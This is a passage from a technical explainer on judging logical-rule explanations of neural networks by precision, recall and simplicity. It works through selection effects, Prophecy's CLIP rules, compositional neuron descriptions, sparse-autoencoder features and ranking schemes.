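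Precision can also be overestimated when it is measured on the data used in the search. Suppose each of the 9,464 bounds in one step of McMillan's search had a true precision of 0.9 and held for 20 images. Each would have a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of having no exceptions, so we would expect about 1,150 of them to have none. The search would return one of these and report a precision of 1.

This is a selection effect: the winning bound scores high partly because it is good and partly by luck, and luck probably contributes more when there are more candidates. The earlier figure of 149 clean cases no longer applies, because it holds only if we choose the formula before looking at the data. Requiring 602 clean cases would give us 95% confidence that none of 9,464 bounds with a precision below 0.98 passes by luck. This figure is cautious, because many of the bounds are about similar features and tend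 to succeed or fail together.

Larger samples help a lot. Even if all 9,464 bounds had a true precision of 0.95, the chance that at least one would have no exceptions in 240 images is only about 4%. McMillan's preferred settings leave at least 240 sevens after three bounds.

Anchors has the same problem on a larger scale, because a review with 20 words has more than a million possible anchors. Lopardo and colleagues proved a bound on the error that holds for all of them at once. It implies that about 22,000 samples per anchor are enough to estimate every precision to within 0.02, with 95% confidence. Estimating the precision of a single anchor to the same standard would need about 4,600. The number of samples per anchor rises only about fivefold for a million candidates because it grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

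With fewer samples, chance has more effect on the explanations. Lopardo and colleagues proved that if a classifier ignores a word, an anchor chosen by exact precision never contains it. This guarantee doesn't hold when precision is estimated, and the released software does sometimes include ignored words in its anchors.

The simplest remedy is to measure the chosen formula on data that wasn't used to choose it. Since we are then testing only one candidate, 149 clean cases are enough again. But the held-out data can be used this way only once. If we test a hundred formulas on it and publish the best, we have used it to choose the formula, and 149 clean cases are no longer enough.

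### Prophecy's rules for CLIP

An experiment with Prophecy, the rule-learning tool of Gopinath and colleagues, shows how misleading a precision estimate can be. The researchers looked for rules that use CLIP's hidden activations to predict whether it will classify an image correctly. CLIP labelled 5,173 pictures as cars or trucks and was right on 98.12% of them. The researchers kept 400 pictures it classified correctly and 97 it got wrong, and recorded 263,168 activations for each. A decision tree then produced rules for "correct" and "incorrect" that had no exceptions in the training data.

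The paper doesn't list how many pictures were in the test set, but we can work it out. The rule for "correct" fitted 277 training pictures, which was 92.33% of the correct ones, so there were 300. The rule for "incorrect" fitted 21, or 43.75%, so there were 48. That leaves 100 correct and 49 incorrect pictures for the test. The published test results fit these totals exactly:

| | Rule for "correct" | Rule for "incorrect" |
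|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 6 | 3 |
| Training pictures that fit | 277 | 21 |
| Training precision | 1 | 1 |
| Test pictures that fit | 103 | 11 |
| Of these, rule was right | 69 | 4 |
| Test precision | 0.670 | 0.364 |
| 95% interval | 0.57 to 0.76 | 0.11 to 0.69 |
| Base rate in the test set | 0.671 | 0.329 |
| Lift | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The rule for "correct" is no better than picking pictures at random, since its precision is 67% on a test set where 67% of the pictures are correct. It fits 69% of the pictures that CLIP got right (69 of 100) and 69% of those that CLIP got wrong (34 of 49). The rule for "incorrect" does slightly better than its base rate, but with only 11 cases, four of them successes, the difference could easily be chance.

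If we ignored the selection effect, we could conclude from 277 training cases without an exception that the precision is at least 0.989. But the tree chose from 263,168 activations, each with up to 347 different cut-offs among the 348 training pictures, which gives about 91 million possible conditions for the first step alone. With so many to choose from, a tree can separate the training pictures almost perfectly even if the activations contain no information about CLIP's mistakes. By contrast, Prophecy's rule for the digit five, which held up on test data, came from only ten units and 60,000 training images.

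The test results don't support Gopinath and colleagues' claim that the CLIP rules "show potential in capturing the logic that impacts VLM behavior" (a VLM is a vision-language model, such as CLIP). They also tried separate rules for correctly classified cars and trucks, but these were less precise than rules that only recognised cars or trucks would have been. The car rule was right on 26 of the 44 test pictures that fitted it, a precision of 0.59, which is above the base rate of 0.34. But the test set contained 71 cars, and CLIP classified 50 of them correctly, so a rule that only recognised cars, and contained no information about CLIP's mistakes, would have a precision of 50/71, or 0.70. The truck rule also had a precision of 0.59, compared with 0.64 for a rule that only recognised trucks.

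A different choice of inputs could have made the useless rule for "correct" look precise. If the rule also fits about 69% of both the right and the wrong answers among the original 5,173 pictures, its precision there would be 0.98, because CLIP is right on 98% of them. This precision would meet McMillan's threshold, with thousands of supporting cases and a narrow interval, even though the lift would still be 1.

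A paper that publishes a precision therefore also needs to report the support, the base rate and an interval, all from the same held-out inputs. For the "correct" rule, it would report a precision of 0.67 on 103 pictures, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.76 and a base rate of 0.67.

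## How is simplicity measured, and does a short formula mean an understandable one?

We can measure a formula's simplicity by counting, without the data we need to estimate its precision, but it is hard to decide what to count. McMillan counts atomic predicates. For sets of rules, *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) lists other common measures, including the number of different features, the number of rules and the length of the longest rule.

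These measures can disagree. Here are two formulas about the activations of five units, where ∨ means "or":

- F: u₁ ≥ 1 ∧ u₁ ≤ 4 ∧ u₂ ≥ 2 ∧ u₂ ≤ 5
- G: u₃ ≥ 1 ∨ u₄ ≥ 2 ∨ u₅ ≥ 3

F is one rule with four conditions. G amounts to three rules, because any one of its parts is enough to make it true.

| Measure | F | G | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic predicates | 4 | 3 | G |
| Length including connectives | 7 | 5 | G |
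| Longest rule | 4 | 1 | G |
| Distinct features | 2 | 3 | F |
| Rules | 1 | 3 | F |

Counting the connectives as well doesn't change how the formulas rank by length here, because n predicates always need n − 1 connectives. It can change the ranking in a language that also has "not". A small change of notation matters more, because if we allow "u₁ is between 1 and 4" as a single predicate, F has only two predicates and becomes shorter than G.

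The right measure of simplicity depends on what the reader has to work out. Someone who has to find out what each unit responds to will want a formula with few features, while someone who checks the formula by hand will want one with few comparisons.

Gopinath and colleagues call a pattern minimal if dropping any unit from it makes the rule false, a standard that doesn't involve counting. In their network with four hidden units, "h₁ on and h₂ off" is minimal because neither half guarantees class 1 by itself. But "h₃ on" guarantees class 1 with a single predicate, so a minimal formula isn't necessarily the shortest.

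### A penalty for relying on many concepts

Another approach is to train the network so that short formulas can describe it. In *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) built networks that take human-named concepts as input, such as the colour of a bird's wings. For each class, every concept j has a share of relevance αⱼ, which depends on the size of the weights that connect it to the rest of the network. The shares add up to 1. Training minimises the prediction error plus a multiple of the entropy of these shares:

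H = −Σ αⱼ log αⱼ

Entropy is zero when one concept has all the relevance, and highest when all concepts have equal shares. It can be lower for a network that uses more concepts. A network that gives two concepts shares of 0.5 each has an entropy of 0.69, while one that gives three concepts shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.39. This ordering matches the number of concepts in their formulas. Barbiero and colleagues leave out any concept with less than half the relevance of the top one, so the first network would get a formula about two concepts and the second a formula about one.

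They then record which combinations of the remaining concepts lead to the class. Each combination becomes a conjunction, and "or" joins the conjunctions. To measure complexity, they put the formula in this standard form and count its terms. The count depends on whether the formula has been simplified first. For instance, their example "(person and nose) or (not person and nose)" simplifies to "nose".

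The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. On a task with 200 bird species, the network's accuracy was 92.95%, compared with 93.10% for an ordinary network and 81.62% for a decision tree of limited height. But the formulas sometimes changed between training runs. Barbiero and colleagues trained each network five times and measured how often the same concepts appeared in the formulas. This consistency score was 100% for telling odd digits from even ones, but 29% for predicting whether intensive-care patients would recover. Several short formulas probably fit the patient data about equally well, so a short formula from one training run may not be the only reasonable one.

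### The language decides the length

The length of a formula also depends on which connectives are allowed, as the odd-and-even task shows. Barbiero and colleagues write the correct rule for odd digits as five statements, from "is one" to "is nine", joined by "exclusive or". Strictly, a chain of exclusive ors is true when an odd number of its parts are true. Without that connective, the standard form needs 16 conjunctions of five conditions each, 80 in total. But each image shows only one digit, so five statements joined by an ordinary "or" are equivalent here.

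More powerful atomic predicates, such as the bounds on weighted sums that McMillan suggested, can shorten a formula further. Suppose a rule requires 30 units to be off. If activations can't be negative, all 30 are off exactly when

u₁ + u₂ + … + u₃₀ ≤ 0

This is one atomic predicate instead of 30, it is true of exactly the same inputs, and it is no easier to understand.

When a predicate can use weighted sums, some predictions have a perfect one-predicate explanation. In a two-class network, each score is usually a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, so "class 1 has the higher score" is a single inequality about that layer. Like "h₃ on", it only restates the last step of the calculation. Counting distinct features reveals the problem, because the inequality still mentions every unit with a non-zero weight.

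The same behaviour can also look simple or very complicated depending on which layer we use to describe it. Gopinath and colleagues warned that a rule close to the output can be short but uninteresting. Rules that involve earlier layers can instead be too complicated. In the collision-avoidance network, the researchers split a single rule about the fifth layer into rules that fix every unit up to that layer, and proved 3,600 of these.

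Comparing the lengths of two formulas therefore makes sense only if they use the same language and the same layer. Even then, anyone can shorten a formula by naming part of it, but the reader has to learn what the name means.

### Do people find shorter rules easier?

Psychologists have long known that such names can help. George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, but an item can be a group. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) give the example of "CIAFBINSA", which is easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Barbiero and colleagues set a limit of about nine terms on what laypeople can handle, based on the same memory research rather than on a test of whether people understood their formulas.

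Lage and colleagues did run such tests, with rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. One rule linked the conditions "rainy and grumpy, or calm" to dairy or vegetables. Participants did three kinds of task:

- predict what the system would recommend
- check whether a given recommendation was right
- decide whether changing one observation would change that answer

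The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same conditions recurred. They measured accuracy, speed and how easy people found the rules to use. New concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did, and the trends were consistent across all three tasks and both subject areas. This suggests that counting symbols misses an important part of what makes rules hard to use, because it treats familiar and newly defined terms alike.

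*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) describes six experiments that varied the same three things, each with 100 recruits. The researchers kept only people who did well enough on practice questions, which left 88 and 73 in the two experiments on length. A review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), reports that longer explanations led to lower accuracy, slower answers and lower ratings in a study of this design. Because of the practice test, those results come from people who could already use such rules fairly well.

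People don't always prefer short rules. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people about rules that computers had learned in four subject areas. They found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and in two of the areas people preferred longer ones.

The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different things. Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish comprehensibility, or how accurately people apply a rule, from plausibility, or how likely they are to accept it as an explanation. A long rule can be convincing even if it is slow to apply. People rarely find a rule convincing if it always predicts the most common class, although such a rule is very easy to apply.

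Fürnkranz and colleagues relate the preference for longer rules to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together more probable than one of them alone. But preferring a longer rule isn't always a mistake, since an extra condition can make a rule more precise.

A convincing explanation can also do harm. Lage and colleagues cite a study of clinical software in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much. If a formula is meant to help someone predict what a network will do, experiments on how well people use rules are more relevant than experiments on which rules they like.

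These experiments can't settle whether a short formula about hidden units is understandable, because their rules used familiar words for things people can check, such as "rainy". People can't tell whether unit 76 is at least 3.5 by looking at a picture.

### What do the units respond to?

A formula about three units is much more useful if we can describe in words what makes each unit active. Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for such descriptions in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. They explained one unit with a formula about human concepts, such as "(water or river) and not blue", whereas McMillan explained a prediction with a formula about units.

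They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier trained to recognise scenes, and used pictures in which people had labelled 1,105 concepts. They counted a unit as active at the pixels where its activation was in its top 0.5%. The score for a description is its intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = pixels where the unit is active and the description is true / pixels where at least one of these holds

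For example, suppose a unit is active at 100 pixels, a description is true of 200, and 50 pixels are in both groups. The two groups cover 250 pixels in total, so the IoU is 50/250, or 0.2. If we treat the description as a formula that predicts when the unit is active, its precision is 50/200 and its recall is 50/100. In general,

1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1

A high IoU therefore requires both high precision and high recall.

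Mu and Andreas built their formulas one concept at a time, keeping the ten best formulas at each length. The average IoU was 0.059 with a single concept and 0.099 with up to ten, and formulas longer than ten concepts improved it little. For one unit, a longer formula was much easier to understand correctly. The unit's best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula raised the IoU to 0.17 and listed pitches, courts and baseball fields while excluding football fields, so the unit seems to detect sports fields in general.

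Even the longer formulas fit loosely. By the equation above, a description with an IoU of 0.099 must have a precision or a recall of 0.18 or less. The low IoU is partly due to the cut-off, which makes each unit active at only 0.5% of pixels. If a concept covers 5% of pixels, its IoU can't exceed 0.1, even for a unit that responds to nothing else. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) found in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that moving the cut-off also changes which descriptions score highest.

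Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the units by hand. They judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% mixed at least some unrelated ones. The 88 meaningful units fell into three groups:

| Kind of unit | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One idea, described by related words | 50 | Towers |
| One idea, described by unrelated words | 28 | "Cradle or bus or fire escape", for vertical rails |
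| A narrower version of a labelled concept | 10 | "(Water or river) and not blue" |

The second group shows that a description can look confused just because the dataset has no label for the right concept.

If each unit in a three-unit formula had the same 69% chance of being meaningful, independently of the others, all three would be meaningful about a third of the time (0.69³ ≈ 0.33). This is only a rough guide because McMillan's digit network is very different, but he also found its units hard to interpret.

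A unit with a clear description doesn't necessarily help the network make correct predictions. Mu and Andreas also studied a language network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The IoU kept rising as formulas grew beyond 30 concepts, but some short formulas were already informative. One unit favoured "contradiction" when the first sentence contained "man" and the second didn't. The image network tended to be more accurate when units with a higher IoU were active (a correlation of 0.31), while the language network tended to be less accurate (−0.60). In the language network, the units that short formulas described best seemed to rely on crude shortcuts.

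### Longer descriptions and better searches

IoU is a poor guide to how long a description should be, because a search that allows more concepts can nearly always find a higher score. In *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021) compared single concepts with three-concept formulas in four image networks and found that the longer formulas had a higher IoU for almost every unit.

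Makinwa and colleagues proposed another score, detection accuracy, which is the share of images containing what a description refers to in which the unit responds to it. On this score, the single concept was better for 38% to 56% of units, depending on the network. When they lengthened formulas only while detection accuracy kept improving, 245 of ResNet-18's 512 units ended up with a single concept. By inspection, they judged that this concept summed up the longer formula in 179 of these cases. In the other 66, the search had failed to find a longer formula with a higher score.

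Until recently, nobody knew how far such searches fell short of the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presented the first method guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU, within the usual rules about how concepts combine. For each partial formula, the method calculates a ceiling on the score that any extension could reach, and it drops the partial formula if another formula is guaranteed to score higher. The ceiling is never too low, so the search can't discard the best formula. For formulas of up to three concepts on the hardest dataset, it took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly the same as Mu and Andreas's original search.

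On that dataset, where several labels often apply to the same pixel, the older search returned a different formula from the optimal one for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. The optimal formulas raised IoU only slightly. For the ResNet-18 units where the two methods disagreed, average IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077.

Some of the differences affected only the meaning. The older search described one unit as "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room", while the optimal method gave "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit". The two formulas are equally long, and they have the same IoU because no picture in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room. But the first suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, which nobody has tested. Neither IoU nor length can reveal this kind of problem.

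### Features from sparse autoencoders

A network can represent more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several units. If many units mix unrelated concepts, one remedy is to write the formula in terms of learned features instead of units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger learned set. Most of these features are zero on any given input, so "feature 8,720 is above zero" can serve as an atomic predicate.

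Researchers now score these features similarly to formulas. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a small network that plays a game of sorting shapes into four buckets according to a hidden rule. For each of eight concepts (the four shapes and the four buckets), they selected every feature with a precision of at least 0.8. When a concept applied, at least one of its selected features was active 89% of the time on average (recall). But when at least one was active, the concept applied only 62% of the time (precision). For the buckets alone, recall was 100% and precision was 51%.

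A group can be less precise than any of its members because mistakes accumulate when we join features by "or". Suppose four features are each active on ten moves, eight right and two wrong, so each has a precision of 0.8. If the features share the same eight right moves but have no wrong moves in common, the group is active on eight right moves and eight wrong ones, and its precision is 0.5.

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts a sparse autoencoder should find in a real network. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) therefore uses artificial data built from 16,384 known features, and measures each learned feature's precision and recall against the true feature it matches best.

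Joining features with "and" can lower recall, and the number of features a formula needs depends on the autoencoder. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares two autoencoder designs on 15 image and text concepts, using a score that combines precision and recall. In the design that sets negative values to zero, 13 of the concepts scored best with a conjunction of several features. The other design keeps only a fixed number of the highest activations, and for 12 of the 15 concepts, a single feature from it gave the best score across both designs. A one-feature formula may therefore reflect the autoencoder's design as well as the network.

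*ESSI* (2026) measures a concept's simplicity as the smallest number of features, up to 64, that a simple classifier needs to reach 95% of the accuracy it has with all of them. This puts every concept on the same scale, but the classifier uses a weighted sum, so its features aren't separate conditions that a person could check one by one.

Using only a few features doesn't guarantee that those features are meaningful. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out that the usual structural measures don't test whether features match meaningful concepts. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) tested features of two Gemma 2 language models by looking at the ten words or word fragments that each feature most promotes in the output. A feature passed if these were similar in both spelling and meaning and its effect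 was concentrated on a few of them. On average across layers, 24% of features passed in the smaller model and 26% in the larger.

Those percentages depend on the cut-offs. Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median of a chosen layer, so at most about half of that layer's features could have passed. A feature that fails may still have a specific function, such as changing which earlier words the next layer uses, but even a short formula that contains it would be hard to put into words.

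## How are candidates ranked when precision, recall and simplicity conflict?

Many formulas can be true of the same image and predict the same output. The most precise formula is rarely both the shortest and the one that holds for the most images, so a search needs a way to rank them. The ranking depends largely on how much recall matters, which depends on whether we want to explain one prediction or describe a whole class.

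### What recall is for

McMillan wants some recall because it shows how widely an explanation applies beyond the case at hand and guards against overfitting. A formula about one seven that is also true of 12% of the network's other sevens describes something those images have in common, while a formula that is true of no other image may describe an accident of one person's handwriting.

Neither purpose requires high recall. Suppose someone asks why the network classified a seven with a crossbar as a seven. A precise formula about the crossbar is a good answer even if only 10% of sevens have a crossbar. Requiring high recall would make the answer worse, because the formula would also have to be true of sevens without one and so couldn't mention the crossbar.

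A description of a whole class needs high recall. Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods by Answer Set Programming*, distinguish local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global ones, which approximate the behaviour of the whole model. They test local explanations on precision and coverage, and add recall for global ones. A formula with a recall of 0.123 would leave out 88% of sevens if it were used as a global description of them.

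Ofek (2024), in *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer*, looks for short conjunctions that describe entire groups in a table of data. In a census table, the two-condition description "aged between 16 and 35, with an education level between 4 and 13" fits 92% of one group (a recall of 0.92), and 96% of the people it fits belong to that group (a precision of 0.96). A short formula with such high precision and recall exists only when the members of a group resemble one another in a few simple ways. People write sevens in several ways, so a short conjunction that fits nearly all sevens will probably also fit other digits.

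### Five formulas and six rankings

Suppose a search finds five formulas for "seven", all true of the image we want to explain. As before, the network classifies 1,000 of 10,000 images as sevens.

| Formula | Conditions | Images that satisfy it | Sevens among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 48 | 0.960 | 0.048 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 3 | 305 | 300 | 0.984 | 0.300 | 0.46 |
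| 3 | 6 | 612 | 600 | 0.980 | 0.600 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 2 | 1,000 | 850 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 4 | 296 | 290 | 0.980 | 0.290 | 0.45 |

F1 is a common way to combine precision and recall into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a precision threshold of 0.95 and, where it applies, a minimum recall of 0.1, the usual schemes disagree about which formula is best:

| Ranking scheme | Choice |
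|---|---|
| Highest precision | Formula 2 |
| Meet the precision threshold, then maximise coverage | Formula 3 |
| Meet the precision threshold, then minimise length | Formula 1 |
| Meet the precision and recall minimums, then minimise length | Formula 2 |
| Highest F1 | Formula 4 |
| Keep every formula that no other beats on all criteria | Formulas 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

*BIRDNet* (2026) ranks rules about hidden units by precision. It also reports lift, which is precision divided by the base rate of the predicted class, because a rule can have high precision just because that class is common. Lift helps compare rules that predict different classes. Among rules that predict the same class, it gives the same order as precision because they share a base rate.

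As Yu and colleagues define Anchors, it should return the rule with the highest coverage among those that are true of the input and reach the precision threshold with the required confidence. Formula 3 ranks first under this scheme, despite having twice as many conditions as formula 2. Using coverage has the odd effect of counting exceptions in a formula's favour. A formula true of 610 sevens and no other digit would have better precision and recall than formula 3, but would rank below it because formula 3 is true of 612 images. Maximising recall instead of coverage avoids this.

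We rank candidates by precision first, then by length. Formula 1 has only two conditions, but just 50 images satisfy it, and two of them are exceptions. With two exceptions, we would need 124 images that satisfy the formula to show a precision of at least 0.95, so its high precision on these 50 could easily be luck.

**Precision and recall, then length.** A minimum recall of 0.1 removes formula 1 and leaves formula 2 as the shortest. This is close to McMillan's goal in his search, although he also wants recall to be as high as possible. Raising the minimum to 0.5 would change the choice to formula 3. This scheme still seems the most sensible of the six for explaining a single prediction, because we can set the minimum precision and recall according to how much certainty and reach we need, and then choose the shortest formula that meets both.

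**Highest F1.** Formula 4 has the best F1 even though it is wrong about 15% of the images that satisfy it. The reason is easier to see if we write the score in terms of counts:

F1 = 2 × sevens that satisfy the formula / (images that satisfy it + all sevens)

If we use "or" to add a rule that covers new images, F1 rises whenever the rule's precision is more than half the current F1. Formula 3 has an F1 of 0.74, so adding a rule with a precision of 0.4 would improve its score. This may be acceptable when describing a whole class, where missing a seven can matter as much as wrongly including a one, but it makes little sense when explaining why one image got its prediction.

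Other combined scores have similar problems. Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026), in *PREF-XAI*, explain a neural network's predictions with rules about its inputs, and let users decide what matters. A user ranks a few rules, and the method looks for weights that reproduce the ranking. The weights apply to the features that a rule mentions and to three general criteria:

- the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule and get the prediction
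- the length of the rule, as a penalty
- confirmation, which is P(I | B) − P(I | not B)

For formula 4, confirmation is 850/1,000 − 150/9,000, or 0.83. The 150 exceptions lower the score by less than 0.02 because they are divided by the 9,000 images of other digits. Formula 4 is best or joint best on all three criteria, so no weighting of them could rank another formula above it. A user who wants high precision would have to filter the formulas by precision before ranking them.

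Different sets of weights can also reproduce the same ranking but order the remaining rules differently. Greco and colleagues therefore sample 10,000 compatible sets, then either average the weights or show the user every rule that comes first under at least one set.

One formula dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the formulas that no other formula dominates. Formula 2 dominates formula 5 because it is shorter, more precise and has higher recall. No formula dominates any of the remaining four, so the user chooses among them.

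*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) uses this approach for sets of rules that imitate a whole neural network. Its search creates new rule sets from old ones and keeps a front of accuracy against the total number of conditions. It favours candidates in parts of the front with few others, so that it doesn't settle too early on one level of complexity. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) applies the same approach to length, support and confidence (another name for precision).

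A Pareto front avoids arbitrary weights, but it depends on which criteria we include. If we ignored length, formula 1 would no longer be on the front, because formula 2 has better precision and recall. If we include length, the always-true formula is on the front, because no formula has fewer conditions or higher recall, so we still need a minimum precision. A Pareto front also treats small differences the same as large ones. Formula 2 is more precise than formula 5 only because it has five exceptions in 305 images rather than six in 296.

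### How much simplicity does a little uncertainty buy?

Wang and colleagues limit the length of an explanation instead of fixing its precision. They look for the set of at most k input features that gives the highest average score for the prediction, and break ties in favour of the set whose values are most common. Running the search for several values of k shows how much the score rises as more features are allowed.

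They tried this on 50 MNIST images of threes and fives, using the same decision forest as in their comparison with Anchors. They plotted each explanation's average score against the probability that an image would match it. Explanations with slightly weaker guarantees were more likely to match other images and tended to be smaller, and the gain was steepest near complete certainty.

Their average results for explanations of different sizes show the same pattern. The last column converts their average log probabilities into typical frequencies, assuming natural logarithms:

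| Pixels in the explanation | Precision | Images that match it |
|---|---|---|
| As many as Anchors used | 0.86 | 1 in 21 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 1 in 130,000 |

Cutting the explanation from 20 pixels to ten makes it apply to nearly 20 times as many images, while raising the exceptions from almost none to about one in a hundred. Adding the last ten pixels is even less worthwhile, because it makes matches about six times rarer without changing the rounded precision. With fewer than ten pixels, though, precision soon drops a lot.

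On census data with 11 features, Wang and colleagues compared their explanations with the shortest ones that allow no exceptions, which needed 4.3 features on average. Two features, less than half as many, were enough for an average precision of 0.95. Reaching 0.98 took three features, and 0.99 took four. Wang and colleagues expect larger reductions in length with more features or more complex models, but the exhaustive search was feasible only on a small table.

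All these precisions come from Wang and colleagues' fitted model of the data, and the explanations are about inputs. The results suggest that setting the precision threshold slightly below 1 simplifies formulas enough to justify the small loss of precision, but they don't show how much it would simplify formulas about hidden units.

### Rules for features that people can name

Feature-guided analysis uses formulas about hidden units to detect a named feature of the input, such as a circle or a pedestrian. The conclusion B is then "the image contains a circle" instead of "the network predicts seven". The method learns rules from a decision tree and discards mixed paths, as Gopinath and colleagues did for their layer rules. But this tree separates images by whether people have labelled them as having the feature, and the method keeps only the unmixed path that the most training images follow.

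This amounts to fixing the precision at 1 on the training data and then maximising recall, with no limit on length.

The method's original tests used TaxiNet, which helps aircraft follow the centre line of a runway, and YOLOv4-Tiny, which detects objects in street scenes. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, couldn't repeat those tests exactly, because the code was not public and TaxiNet belonged to Boeing. They wrote their own version and applied it to MNIST and to microscope images of three types of lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. The averages on test data were:

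| Dataset | Precision | Recall | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 76.7% | 61.9% | 3.5 |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | 74.3% | 32.1% | 18.1 |
| MNIST | 99.6% | 60.3% | 23.4 |
| Lymphoma | 99.4% | 46.1% | 14.0 |

Every rule had a precision of 100% on its training data, so the low test precision in the first two rows is a sign of overfitting. The runway tests had only 450 labelled images. One rule, for runways without skid marks, fitted just five training images and had a test precision of zero. By contrast, MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit.

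Across three MNIST networks, precision ranged only from 99.6% to 99.8%, while average recall ranged from 60% to 82%. We would expect this from a method that requires perfect precision on the training data, because features that are harder to separate lead to rules that cover fewer examples or are longer. On the first network, recall was 90% for the digit 1 but 29% for "a straight line", which covers the digits 1, 4 and 7.

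These MNIST results reveal less about hidden units than they seem to, because six of the ten single-digit rules for the first network concern its last ten units, which hold the scores for the ten digits. The rule for five first requires the score for five to be above 6.68, so it partly restates the network's output. The number of conditions is also misleading, because some are redundant. The rule for the digit 1 requires the same unit to be above both 4.34 and 5.34, so the first condition is unnecessary.

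The lymphoma test was also easier than it sounds. Formica and colleagues cut 374 images into small patches and kept only those that an existing network classified with a score above 95%. One of the networks they tested has the same design as that existing network. High precision on these patches therefore doesn't show how well the rules would do on patches with lower scores.

### Joining rules to raise recall

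The decision tree finds many pure paths, but feature-guided analysis keeps only one. In March 2026, Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, proposed joining several of them with "or". Their example has 4,000 test images with the named feature and these two rules, each with two conditions:

- unit 31 ≤ 4.32 ∧ unit 45 ≤ 1.94
- unit 31 > 4.32 ∧ unit 39 ≤ 3.29

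| Rule | Matches with the feature | Matches without it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,900 | 31 | 98.9% | 72.5% |
| Second | 1,100 | 221 | 83.3% | 27.5% |
| Joined | 4,000 | 252 | 94.1% | 100% |

One rule requires unit 31 to be above 4.32 and the other requires it to be at or below 4.32, so no image can satisfy both, and their recalls add up. Their joint precision is the average of the two precisions, weighted by how many images satisfy each rule, so it can't be lower than the worse rule's precision. For overlapping rules, such as those based on sparse-autoencoder features, the joint precision can be lower than that of either rule.

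Whether the joined formula is an improvement depends on the ranking scheme. Its F1 is 0.97, compared with 0.84 for the first rule alone. But it has four conditions instead of two, and it would fail a precision threshold of 0.95, which the first rule meets.

The joint precision can also mislead someone who wants to understand one image. Joining the rules describes the class better, but for an image that satisfies the second rule, the relevant precision is still 83.3%, not the joint 94.1%.

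Formica and colleagues compared three ways to decide how many rules to join, always starting with those that have the highest training recall. They took a fixed number of rules, added rules until training recall reached a target, or took every rule with above-average recall. They used the MNIST and lymphoma datasets again. On the MNIST network with the lowest recall in the earlier study, the averages over 14 named features were:

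| Rules joined | Test precision | Test recall | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.7% | 59.6% | 20 |
| Ten | 98.8% | 85.3% | Under 200 |
| Enough for 95% training recall | 97.4% | 91.9% | 780 |

Using ten rules raised recall by almost 26 percentage points and lowered precision by less than one point. Formica and colleagues call the loss of precision negligible, but the share of exceptions roughly quadrupled, from 0.3% to 1.2%. The extra rules fit fewer training images, so they are more likely to have perfect training precision by chance. The last row adds less than seven points of recall and uses about four times as many conditions as the ten rules.

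Recall rose most for the straight-line feature, from 28% to 85%. A class that covers several shapes seems to need several conjunctions. On one lymphoma network, ten rules raised average recall from 54% to 85%, while precision fell from 99.6% to 98.9%.

A second lymphoma network needed far fewer conditions. A single rule with an average of 4.5 conditions had a recall of 89%, and about 11 conditions were enough for 96%. Ten rules reached 99% but needed 55 conditions and, for one type of lymphoma, reduced precision from 99.6% to 93.5%.

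Formica and colleagues plotted the options on Pareto fronts and chose ten rules as a reasonable compromise, while noting that the best choice depends on the application. They also report higher test recall on MNIST with a recall target of 80% than with one of 90%. This looks wrong, because the rules selected for the 90% target include all those selected for 80%, so their recall can't be lower.

Ten joined rules on the first MNIST network had almost the same average recall as single rules on another network (85.3% and 85.5%), and the single rules were slightly more precise. A long formula may therefore be due to how a particular network represents a class, even when the class has a short description in another network.

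## How hard is it to find the shortest formula that is precise enough?

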